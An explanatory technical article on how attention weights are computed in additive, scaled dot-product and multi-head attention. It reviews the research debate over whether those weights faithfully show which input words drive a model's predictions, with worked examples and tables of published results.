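# What Attention Weights Reveal in Scaled Dot-Product, Multi-Head and Self-Attention

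## How attention weights are computed

Attention combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted average, with weights that the neural network computes anew for each input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced it to language processing in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence in a single fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it, and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. To avoid this bottleneck, Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. On English-to-French text, their model scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations, compared with 17.82 for the fixed-vector model they trained on the same data.

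Each word gets one weight, and the weights sum to one, so they are easy to draw as a heat map over the sentence. Researchers soon began to treat the word with the largest weight as the one that contributed most to the output. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lists this practice among the standard ways of interpreting a model. Whether the interpretation is valid depends on what the weights multiply and how many weights there are. Both changed a good deal between the small classifiers on which researchers first tested the interpretation and the transformers behind today's language models.

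### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector (an embedding) for each one. The open model Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each with a vector of 8,192 numbers (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). Below, a text has n tokens, x_j is the vector at position j, and tokens are whole words for simplicity.

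Attention uses a query, which represents whatever the output is being computed for, and a key and a value for each token. Serret explains these names by analogy with a database, which returns the value whose key equals the query. Attention instead returns a weighted average of all the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query.

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, divides the work into three stages. A scoring function first takes the query q and a token's key k_j and returns a single number, the score e_j. The softmax function then converts the n scores into n attention weights:

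$$a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp(e_m)}$$

Last, the network multiplies each token's value vector v_j by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the attended representation:

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j$$

Exponentials are positive, so no finite score produces a weight of exactly zero, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to one. Only differences between scores affect the weights. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, while a token that scores 1 higher than another always gets about 2.7 times its weight. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the attended representation always lies somewhere between the value vectors (in their convex hull, as the monograph proves).

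Two scoring functions dominate the literature. Additive attention, which comes from Bahdanau and colleagues, computes the score with a small neural network:

$$e_j = w^\top \tanh(W_q q + W_k k_j)$$

Here W_q and W_k are learned matrices, w is a learned vector, and tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. Scaled dot-product attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer:

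$$e_j = \frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot product multiplies the query and key coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, where d_k is the number of coordinates. This formula has no learned parameters; those are in the matrices that produce the queries and keys. If the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k, and dividing by the square root of d_k brings the variance back to 1.

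### One attention layer on a recurrent encoder

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate over attention as explanation mostly concerned simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, typically an additive one. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) describes this setup in full.

1. The model looks up the embedding of each of the n words.
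2. An encoder turns the embeddings into n new vectors, h_1 to h_n. The usual encoder is a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks. Each keeps a running state and updates it word by word, one going from left to right and the other from right to left, and h_j joins their two states at word j.
3. A single attention layer scores every h_j. If the task supplies a query, such as the vector for a question about the text, the score depends on that too. Softmax then yields n weights.
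4. The layer returns one weighted sum of the h_j, which here serve as both keys and values.
5. A final classifier, just one linear layer and an output function, turns that sum into a prediction.

The weight in step 2 multiplies an encoder vector that represents more than the word at position j, so calling it "the weight of a word" is imprecise. Bahdanau and colleagues note that each encoder vector carries information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around position j.

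A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the text is the three-word review "a dull film", the encoder produces vectors of just two coordinates, and the task is to estimate the probability that the review is positive. There is no question to answer, so the query term drops out of the additive formula. Let W_k be the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and let w be (2, −1). For "dull", with the encoder vector (1.5, −0.5), tanh gives 0.905 and −0.462, and the score is 2 × 0.905 + 0.462 = 2.27. The same steps for all three words give:

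| Word | Encoder vector | Score | Exponential of score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| dull | (1.5, −0.5) | 2.27 | 9.7 | 0.80 |
| film | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

The exponentials add up to about 12.2, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The first coordinate of the weighted sum is 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.80 × 1.5 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 1.27, and the second, by the same method, is −0.31. If the classifier has learned the coefficients (−2, 2), it computes −2 × 1.27 + 2 × (−0.31) = −3.16. The logistic function converts this to a probability of 0.04, so the model classifies the review as negative. Attention weights are always positive, so the minus sign in −3.16 comes from the classifier's coefficients and the encoder vectors.

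This arrangement produces one weight per input word. Average text length in Jain and Wallace's datasets ranged from 8 words, in an artificial question-answering task, to 2,188 words, in hospital discharge summaries. Translation produces more weights because the attention layer runs once per output word, each time with the model's current state as the query. Translating 20 words into 20 words therefore produces 400 weights, in 20 sets that each sum to one.

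### The transformer layer

Vaswani and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with self-attention, in which every position in the text has its own query, key and value. The layer computes all three from the same vectors, x_1 to x_n, by multiplying them with learned matrices. It then scores position i against all n positions, including i itself, and computes a separate attended representation for each position. "A dull film" now has nine weights instead of the classifier's three, because each word has one weight for every word in the phrase, and those three weights sum to one.

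These formulas don't depend on word order. The monograph proves that shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, so transformers need a separate signal of position. Vaswani and colleagues add this signal to the embeddings. Models that generate text from left to right also apply a mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero.

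A transformer layer runs several of these computations side by side. Each one is a head, with query, key and value matrices of its own. For head h, the weight that position i gives to token j is

$$a(h,i,j) = \frac{\exp\left(q_{h,i}^\top k_{h,j} / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_{h,i}^\top k_{h,m} / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

and the head returns the sum of its value vectors under these weights. Vaswani and colleagues argue that a single head would have to average over different kinds of information at different positions, and that several heads avoid this. The heads are narrow. With a model width d of 512 and H = 8 heads, keys and values have d/H = 64 coordinates each, which keeps the total cost close to that of one full-width head.

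The layer then puts the H attended representations for a position end to end, which restores the full width of 512, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W^O with H × d_v rows and d columns, where d_v is the width of a value vector. One can cut this matrix into H blocks of d_v rows, one block for each head. Passing a token's vector through a head's value matrix and then through that head's block gives the projected value vector:

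$$u(h,j) = x_j W^V_h W^O_h$$

This is what head h adds to the layer's output at position i per unit of the weight a(h,i,j), so the whole layer can be written as a sum over heads and tokens.

The layer then adds the old x_i to the attention output at position i to give the new vector at that position. This residual connection carries a token's own vector forward regardless of the token's attention weight on itself. A normalisation step rescales the sum, though in many later models it comes before the attention step instead, as Serret notes. A small feed-forward network with its own residual connection then processes each position separately, which completes the layer. The next layer takes the resulting n vectors as its x_1 to x_n and repeats the procedure with different matrices. The original transformer used six such layers to encode the source sentence and six slightly different ones to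 generate the translation.

An older attention-based classifier computes one set of 128 weights for a 128-token text. For the same text, a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer computes 12 × 12 × 128 × 128 = 2,359,296 weights, in 18,432 sets that each sum to one. A left-to-right mask sets nearly half of these weights to zero, leaving about 1.2 million. Doubling the length of the text doubles the number of weights in the classifier and quadruples it in the transformer.

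### Scoring, heads and the source of the queries

Transformer attention differs from older attention in three separate design choices, which are the scoring function, the number of heads, and where the queries and keys come from. The third determines whether attention layers can be stacked. Self-attention returns one vector per token, so another layer can process its output in the same way. The classifier's attention layer returns only a single vector, which leaves no sequence for another layer to process.

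The choices are independent. Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (*Attention in Natural Language Processing*, 2019) and Brauwers and Frasincar (*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, 2022) both classify attention models along dimensions they call orthogonal, which designers can combine as they like. The independence also holds in practice, since published models have varied each choice.

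Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with additive and with scaled dot-product scoring on the same encoders, so that only the scoring differed. Vaswani and colleagues kept the scoring function the same and trained transformers with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads, which achieved English-to-German BLEU scores of 24.9, 25.5, 25.8, 25.8 and 25.4. Because they held the amount of computation constant, the keys shrank from 512 coordinates with one head to 16 with 32 heads. In a separate test with eight heads, narrower keys alone lowered the score, so some of the drop at 32 heads may come from the narrower keys.

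The decoder of the original transformer has two kinds of attention layer: self-attention layers, and layers that take their queries from the translation so far and their keys and values from the source sentence. Both use eight heads and scaled dot products. Multi-head attention can also use additive scoring. *Repulsive Attention* (2020), which proposes a training method for multi-head models, treats additive and dot-product scoring as alternatives.

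| Model | Scoring | Heads | Queries from | Keys from | Weights per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahdanau and colleagues, translation | additive | 1 | translator's state | source sentence | n per output word |
| Jain and Wallace, classifier | additive or scaled dot-product | 1 | question or second text, if any | input text | n |
| Vaswani and colleagues, self-attention layer | scaled dot-product | 8 | the sequence itself | the same sequence | 8 × n × n |
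| Vaswani and colleagues, source-reading layer | scaled dot-product | 8 | translation so far | source sentence | 8 × n per output position |

Galassi and colleagues observe that writers use "self-attention" for several different things, including attention with no query. That usage would cover the classifier that read "a dull film", which has one set of weights, no stack of layers, and very little computation in common with a transformer's self-attention. A finding about "self-attention weights" may therefore concern either kind of model. Comparisons between a BiLSTM classifier with additive scoring and a transformer are also hard to interpret, because the two models differ in their scoring, their heads and the source of their queries. Any of these could explain a difference in how well the weights track importance.

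## What it takes for a weight to show importance

A heat map that shows a weight of 0.80 on "dull" in "a dull film" doesn't by itself establish that "dull" made the classifier call the review negative, though someone who sees it will probably conclude that. This conclusion is a claim about importance, meaning how much the prediction depends on the word.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished two standards for judging such a claim. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a second network learns from human-written explanations to justify each of a classifier's decisions. Its text may be very convincing, but nothing ensures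 that it describes what the classifier computed. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since faithfulness can have legal consequences.

An explanation can be faithful even when the model's prediction is wrong. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) still call a model interpretable when its output is wrong, as long as the explanation accurately identifies the factors behind that output. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate over attention, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

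Researchers can't directly observe a word's true importance in a neural network, so they compare the attention weights with something they can measure, such as how much the prediction changes when they delete the word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes these measurements as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. It still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

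### From a large weight to an important word

The inference from weight to importance needs several premises, and in a classifier with one attention layer each of them comes down to simple arithmetic. Let θ stand for the coefficients of the final classifier. Before the logistic function, the classifier computes

$$\theta^\top z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \, \theta^\top h_j$$

The first premise is that the prediction depends on the weighted sum z. This holds because z is the final classifier's only input.

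The second premise is that a larger weight gives a word a larger share of z. Word j adds a_j h_j to z, so the length of its vector matters as much as its weight. A word with half the weight of another but a vector three times as long adds more.

The third premise is that a larger share of z has a larger effect on the prediction. That effect is a_j θ^⊤h_j, so it also depends on the direction of h_j. With θ = (−2, 2), "dull" contributes −4.0 per unit of weight, while "a" and "film" contribute 0.2 each. After multiplying by the weights, the contributions are about −3.2 for "dull" and 0.02 for each of the others. The word with the largest weight has by far the largest effect, so this heat map happens to be right.

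A small change to the example breaks the pattern. If the encoder had produced (0.6, 0.6) for "film" instead of (0.5, 0.6), the weight on "film" would have risen from 0.12 to 0.14, but the word's contribution would have fallen to zero, because −2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 = 0. The word "a" would then have affected the prediction more than "film", despite its lower weight of 0.08.

All of this concerns the encoder vectors. To draw conclusions about the words, one must also assume that h_j represents word j, which is only partly true in a BiLSTM. This assumption mattered a great deal in the experiments.

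### Rank correlation with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should rank words in much the same order as other measures of importance. One measure they used was leave-one-out, in which they deleted one word at a time, reran the model and recorded how much the output changed. The other was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input at one position changes, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed.

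They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. A τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The table gives the mean τ for each class, with either a BiLSTM or a much simpler "averaging" encoder under the attention layer.

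| Dataset | Task | Weights vs gradient, BiLSTM | Weights vs leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Weights vs gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | sentiment of full reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | world or business news | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
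| Diabetes | diagnosis from hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | acute or chronic, from hospital notes | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| SNLI | relation between two sentences | 0.36, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.43, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.53 |

With the BiLSTM, the attention weights carry only a little information about importance. On 20 Newsgroups, τ was 0.08, so the weights and the gradient ranked only 54% of word pairs in the same order, barely better than chance. Correlations were also low for question answering on CNN articles, at 0.20 with the gradient and 0.16 with leave-one-out.

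The last column is the more instructive one. The averaging encoder passes each word's embedding through one small layer without looking at any other word, so the attention layer does all the mixing. Correlations with the gradient then rise to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. Jain and Wallace had expected this, and the algebra shows why. With the weights held fixed, the gradient at word j is

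$$\frac{\partial\, \theta^\top z}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, \frac{\partial\, \theta^\top h_i}{\partial x_j}$$

where x_j is the word's embedding. In the averaging model word j affects only its own vector h_j, so every term except i = j disappears and the gradient is directly proportional to a_j. In a BiLSTM word j affects every h_i, and its gradient involves the weights of all the other positions too. Some of the high correlation is therefore built into the measure. Leave-one-out avoids this, since it recomputes the weights after each deletion, and there too the averaging encoder scored about 0.375 higher on average than the BiLSTM.

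One objection to τ is that it counts every pair of words, including the many pairs in a long text where neither word matters and the order is arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that such noise should lower every correlation, yet gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either (SNLI was the exception). They left open the possibility that the rankings might agree well on the few most important words and differ only further down.

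### Setting weights to zero

An erasure test is more direct, because the researcher removes what is supposed to be important and checks how the output changes. Serrano and Smith ran one inside the model by setting chosen attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to one, and passing the new weighted sum to the final classifier. In "a dull film", zeroing the weight on "dull" leaves weights of 0.40 and 0.60 on the other two words and raises the probability of a positive review from 0.04 to 0.55, so the decision changes from negative to positive. Zeroing the weight on "film" instead lowers the probability to 0.03, and the decision stays negative.

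This test leaves the encoder vectors unchanged, so it doesn't depend on whether a vector represents its word. It measures only how well the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer. Serrano and Smith describe this as the lowest standard attention might be expected to meet.

Serrano and Smith's models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combined words into sentence vectors and a second that combined those into a document vector. In the hierarchical models, they tested only the second layer.

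The first test compared the effect of removing the highest weight with that of removing another weight picked at random. Removing the highest nearly always changed the output distribution more, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the highest weight exceeded the other by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, removing only the highest weight changed the decision in 8 to 12% of texts, while removing only the random one changed it in roughly 1 to 3%. In 84 to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. Some of this is because long documents often repeat the relevant signal (several sentences of a question may all point to sport), though these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to weigh.

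Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight needed fewer still. For each of the 16 models with an encoder, the number of texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which the attention ranking did. When the encoder was recurrent and the text had hundreds of words, the decision often didn't change until most of the words had been removed, far more than the few with large weights.

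The encoder again made a large difference. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that uses only two neighbours on each side, decisions changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, the number fell further, and attention weights ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words across many positions. Their results agree with those for Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. Because the two studies used different tests, the encoder's effect is probably the most secure finding of the 2019 debate. In these models, a weight is a better guide to a word's importance when the vector it multiplies does not already contain information from the rest of the text.

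### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace also expected very different weights to produce different predictions. If the predictions stay the same, the original heat map seems to explain the output no better than its replacement.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) changed the attention weights in two ways while leaving the encoder vectors unchanged. The permutation test shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and took the median change in the output. The adversarial test used an optimiser to find weights as different as possible from the originals while the output moved by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). Jensen-Shannon divergence measured the difference between two sets of weights. It runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words.

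Shuffling the weights often changed the prediction very little, even when one word had a large weight. The optimiser frequently found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial ones emphasised "was", but the model gave the review the same score of 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights moved the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

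Diabetes was an exception. When the model classed patients as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and it was hard to find adversarial weights that differed strongly from the original ones. Jain and Wallace think a few words in the notes indicate the diagnosis almost by themselves, so the prediction fails when the weights miss them.

### The objection that weights belong to a trained model

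Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the inference from shuffled and adversarial weights. A network learns its attention parameters together with all its others, so a researcher may insert weights that no trained model would compute. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is unsurprising that alternatives exist. Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention module might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

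Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. This is more convincing for plausibility than for faithfulness. Someone who says that the model called the review negative because of "waste" normally means that the prediction depended on "waste". If the weights can change without changing the prediction, that is evidence against this claim. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely agree. They write that if explanation means an account of how inputs lead to outputs, then requiring an explanation to be the only one is well defined and worth testing, provided that the alternative weights come from a properly trained model.

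Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training them with every weight fixed at 1/n. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia. It fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They therefore dropped both news datasets as unsuitable for the debate. This weakens Jain and Wallace's most striking figure, the correlation of 0.08, because it comes from a task in which learned weights hardly mattered. The correlations on Diabetes and Anemia, where the learned weights did matter, are still only 0.38 to 0.47.

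Training the same classifier from eight random starting points showed how much its attention weights vary without adversarial training. The weights stayed similar across runs on SST but differed a good deal for non-diabetic patients, so large differences produced by adversarial training mean less for those patients.

Next they trained complete adversarial models. Each used a single set of parameters for all texts and was trained to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original ones. On IMDB, one model reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. On Diabetes, a similar divergence of 0.646 reduced F1 to 0.690. So retraining removes some of the freedom that Jain and Wallace's method allowed, but on the review datasets a properly trained model can make nearly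 the same predictions with very different attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then took the weights from these models and fixed them in a simpler network that processes each word separately, without any context. If the adversarial weights were as good an account of the text as the ordinary ones, they should help this network equally. F1 scores were:

| Weights in the word-by-word network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
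|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| from the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Ordinary weights evidently highlight words that are informative on their own, while adversarial weights mostly don't, except on the Anemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention contains real information about which words matter for the task.

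It is less clear that this makes the weights faithful. The word-by-word network shows whether a word is useful to *some* classifier, but not whether the BiLSTM that produced the weights relied on it. The adversarial IMDB model classified reviews as well as the ordinary one, even though its weights were a poor guide to which words were useful. Its encoder had probably carried the useful information to other positions, which is also how Serrano and Smith explain their erasure results. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their adversarial models should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful account of a prediction from attention weights.

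Bibal and colleagues add to this evidence experiments in which models learned to rely on words that their attention maps do not show.

### Saliency methods and the trouble with agreement

Jain and Wallace tested attention against gradients and leave-one-out. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention when such measures already exist. They observe that the goal in most of the debate is to find the input words most relevant to a prediction, implicitly for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods are designed for this purpose. Most of them account for the entire computation from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one intermediate step, by which point the vectors may already combine information from several words.

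A simple saliency method multiplies the gradient at a word by the word's own embedding:

$$s_j = \nabla_{x_j} f_c(x_1, \dots, x_n) \cdot x_j$$

where f_c is the model's output for class c. The gradient alone gives sensitivity, or how much the output would move if the input changed slightly. The product estimates how much the actual input contributed, and a model can be sensitive at a position where the actual word adds little. Both take one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the low cost of attention weights isn't much of an argument for using them.

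Saliency methods also have problems, and Bastings and Filippova discuss several. Deleting a word produces a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. The same objection applies to erasure tests, which is why Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights. Some saliency methods also give unreliable results. Any method that gives one number per word can explain a deep non-linear model only in a narrow sense.

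If saliency methods are to be the standard, they should at least agree with one another. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared five of them on five datasets. These included LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of a text, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. With a BiLSTM classifier like Jain and Wallace's, the saliency methods had an average τ of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention. With DistilBERT, a small transformer, they agreed slightly better with attention (0.17) than with each other (0.11). On SST sentences, the τ between Integrated Gradients and another saliency method, DeepLIFT, was 0.87 with the BiLSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT.

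Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop grading explanations by how well they agree with each other. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Some comparisons may also have no right answer. For example, if two words together make a pair of sentences contradictory, it is hard to say which is more important. If agreement were a valid test, at most one of the five methods could be close to the truth for DistilBERT.

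This weakens Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM results less than it might seem. They never claimed that gradients were the ground truth, and their argument rested partly on the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Neely and colleagues found the same kind of gap between attention and the other methods for BiLSTM sentiment classifiers. The gap disappears on SNLI, where attention agreed with DeepLIFT (0.32) better than LIME did (0.17). SNLI was also the exception in Jain and Wallace's comparison. Low correlation with other methods is therefore much stronger evidence against attention when those methods agree with each other.

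Researchers haven't settled on what should replace agreement. *Order in the Court* recommends a series of diagnostic tests from other work. A longer version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), recommends checking whether explanations fit human intuition for the use in question. This tests plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg maintain that human judgement can't establish faithfulness.

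### One layer and one set of weights

The results may also depend on the task. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that altering attention weights damages performance much more in translation and in tasks that compare two texts than in classifying a single text. Most of the experiments above used single-text classification, where a model can often do without attention.

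The range of architectures is narrower still. Wiegreffe and Pinter used only BiLSTMs with one additive attention layer. Jain and Wallace varied the encoder and also tried scaled dot-product scoring, with generally comparable results, but their models always had one attention layer with one set of weights. In their hierarchical models, which had two attention layers, Serrano and Smith tested the last one. The exception is DistilBERT, which Neely and colleagues could include only by combining the weights of its layers into one score per word.

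The argument's first premise was that the prediction depends on a single weighted sum, and a transformer has no such sum. Serrano and Smith listed multi-head attention, scaled dot-product attention and self-attention among the variants they had not tested, writing that these "could have different interpretability properties". Three years later, Bibal and colleagues could name only a few studies of multi-head attention as explanation. Those studies mostly examined what heads reveal about grammar across many texts, rather than why a model made a particular prediction. Bibal and colleagues concluded in their survey that researchers still had to establish how single and multiple heads compare.

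## Additive and scaled dot-product scoring compared

Most of the 2019 experiments used additive scoring, while transformers use scaled dot products. If the scoring function changes what a weight reveals, those experiments are a poor guide to transformers. Bibal and colleagues write in their survey that the two functions generally give the same results, but their only source for this is one sentence in Jain and Wallace. Later studies found differences, some of them large.

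Additive scoring is still used in graph neural networks and multimodal models that need a more expressive score, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs. Transformers use the dot product mainly because it is fast. Vaswani and colleagues note that it can run on highly optimised matrix multiplication code.

### What dividing by √d_k changes

Take a query and a key whose coordinates are all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two matching coordinates then has mean 0 and variance

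$$\mathrm{Var}(q_c k_c) = E[q_c^2]\,E[k_c^2] - \left(E[q_c]\,E[k_c]\right)^2 = 1$$

The dot product is the sum of d_k such products. Variances of independent terms add up, so it has variance d_k and a standard deviation of √d_k. For the 64 coordinates in the original transformer, that is 8. Suppose one token scores a standard deviation above the mean, one exactly at the mean, and one a standard deviation below:

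| | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Without scaling | 8, 0, −8 | 0.9997, 0.0003, 0.0000 |
| Divided by √64 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

Without scaling, a head with random parameters would give almost all the weight to one token, and training would correct this slowly. The derivative of a weight a_j with respect to its own score is a_j(1 − a_j), which is about 0.0003 when the weight is 0.9997 and 0.22 when it is 0.67. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such small gradients explained why unscaled dot products did worse than additive scoring for large d_k, though the two did about equally well for small d_k. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the same risk of a nearly one-hot softmax early in training.

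Scaling puts no limit on what a head can learn to compute, because the query is itself the product of x_i and a learned matrix:

$$\frac{(x_i W^Q) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \left(x_i \, \frac{W^Q}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \cdot k_j$$

A head without scaling can produce the same attention weights as a scaled head by learning a query matrix with entries one-eighth as large. The older multiplicative score, which *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* gives as q^⊤Wk, can also absorb the scaling factor into its matrix W.

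Scaling doesn't keep the weights moderate after training either, since the variance calculation assumes that queries and keys are unrelated. A key identical to the query has a dot product of about 64, which is still 8 after scaling. That key would get a weight of 0.999 alongside two unrelated keys with scores near 0.

The constant does change the course of training, and this can affect how readable the weights are. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, studied a classifier without an encoder, in which the attention layer reads the word embeddings directly. Each word has an attention score and a polarity score:

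$$e_j = \frac{x_j^\top V}{\lambda} \qquad\qquad p_j = x_j^\top \theta$$

Here V is a learned vector that replaces the query, λ is the scaling constant, and θ contains the classifier's coefficients. The polarity score measures how far the word shifts the prediction towards positive or negative per unit of attention weight. Without an encoder, a word has the same two scores in every text.

Sun and Lu counted a word as positive if it was more than three times as common in positive texts as in negative ones, and defined negative words the same way. With λ = 10, the square root of their embedding width of 100, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. A heat map based on such scores would highlight sensible words. With λ = 100 on the film-review sentences of SST, positive words scored lower than neutral ones. Accuracy, in per cent, hardly changed:

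| λ | SST | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 |

The poor results in the first row fit the argument about one-hot weights, because dividing by 0.001 multiplies every score by a thousand. To explain the change between 10 and 100, Sun and Lu worked out how gradient descent moves the attention score of a word:

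$$\frac{d e_j}{dt} = \frac{1}{m\lambda^2}\left[\lambda\,(V^\top\theta)\,\pi_j + \lVert V\rVert^2 \rho_j + \dots\right]$$

where m is the number of training texts. The quantity ρ_j is positive for positive and negative words alike and near zero for neutral ones, so its term raises the scores of all the words that matter (the omitted term has a similar effect). The quantity π_j is positive for positive words and negative for negative words, so its term drives them apart. Because it also contains a factor λ, it dominates when λ is large.

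At λ = 100, the attention scores are so close together that the layer nearly averages the words, and the prediction relies on the polarity scores, which remain informative. When Sun and Lu penalised large values of V^⊤θ, both kinds of polar word again scored above neutral ones, even at large λ, but accuracy did not improve significantly. So changing only a constant can affect whether a classifier's attention scores make sense, while leaving its accuracy nearly the same and the functions it can compute exactly the same. On SST at λ = 10, additive scoring produced a similar pattern to the dot product.

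### Bounded and unbounded scores

Each tanh in an additive score lies between −1 and 1, so the score's absolute value can't exceed the sum of the absolute values in w. In the "a dull film" example, w was (2, −1), which keeps every score between −3 and 3. No word can then have more than e⁶, or about 403, times the weight of another. The largest possible weight is therefore about 0.995 in a three-word text and 0.69 in a text of 179 words, the average length of an IMDB review.

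A dot product grows in proportion to the length of each vector. If the encoder vector of "dull" doubled from (1.5, −0.5) to (3, −1), its additive score would rise from 2.27 to 2.75 and its weight from 0.80 to 0.86. With a scaled dot product and (2, −1) as the query, the score would double from 2.47 to 4.95 and the weight would rise from 0.84 to 0.98.

This contrast is weaker than it looks in the classifiers of the 2019 debate. Training can raise the upper limit on additive scores by enlarging w. A dot product with a fixed query also has an upper limit, because the coordinates of a BiLSTM's output always lie between −1 and 1. The toy vectors, chosen for easy arithmetic, don't stay within this range.

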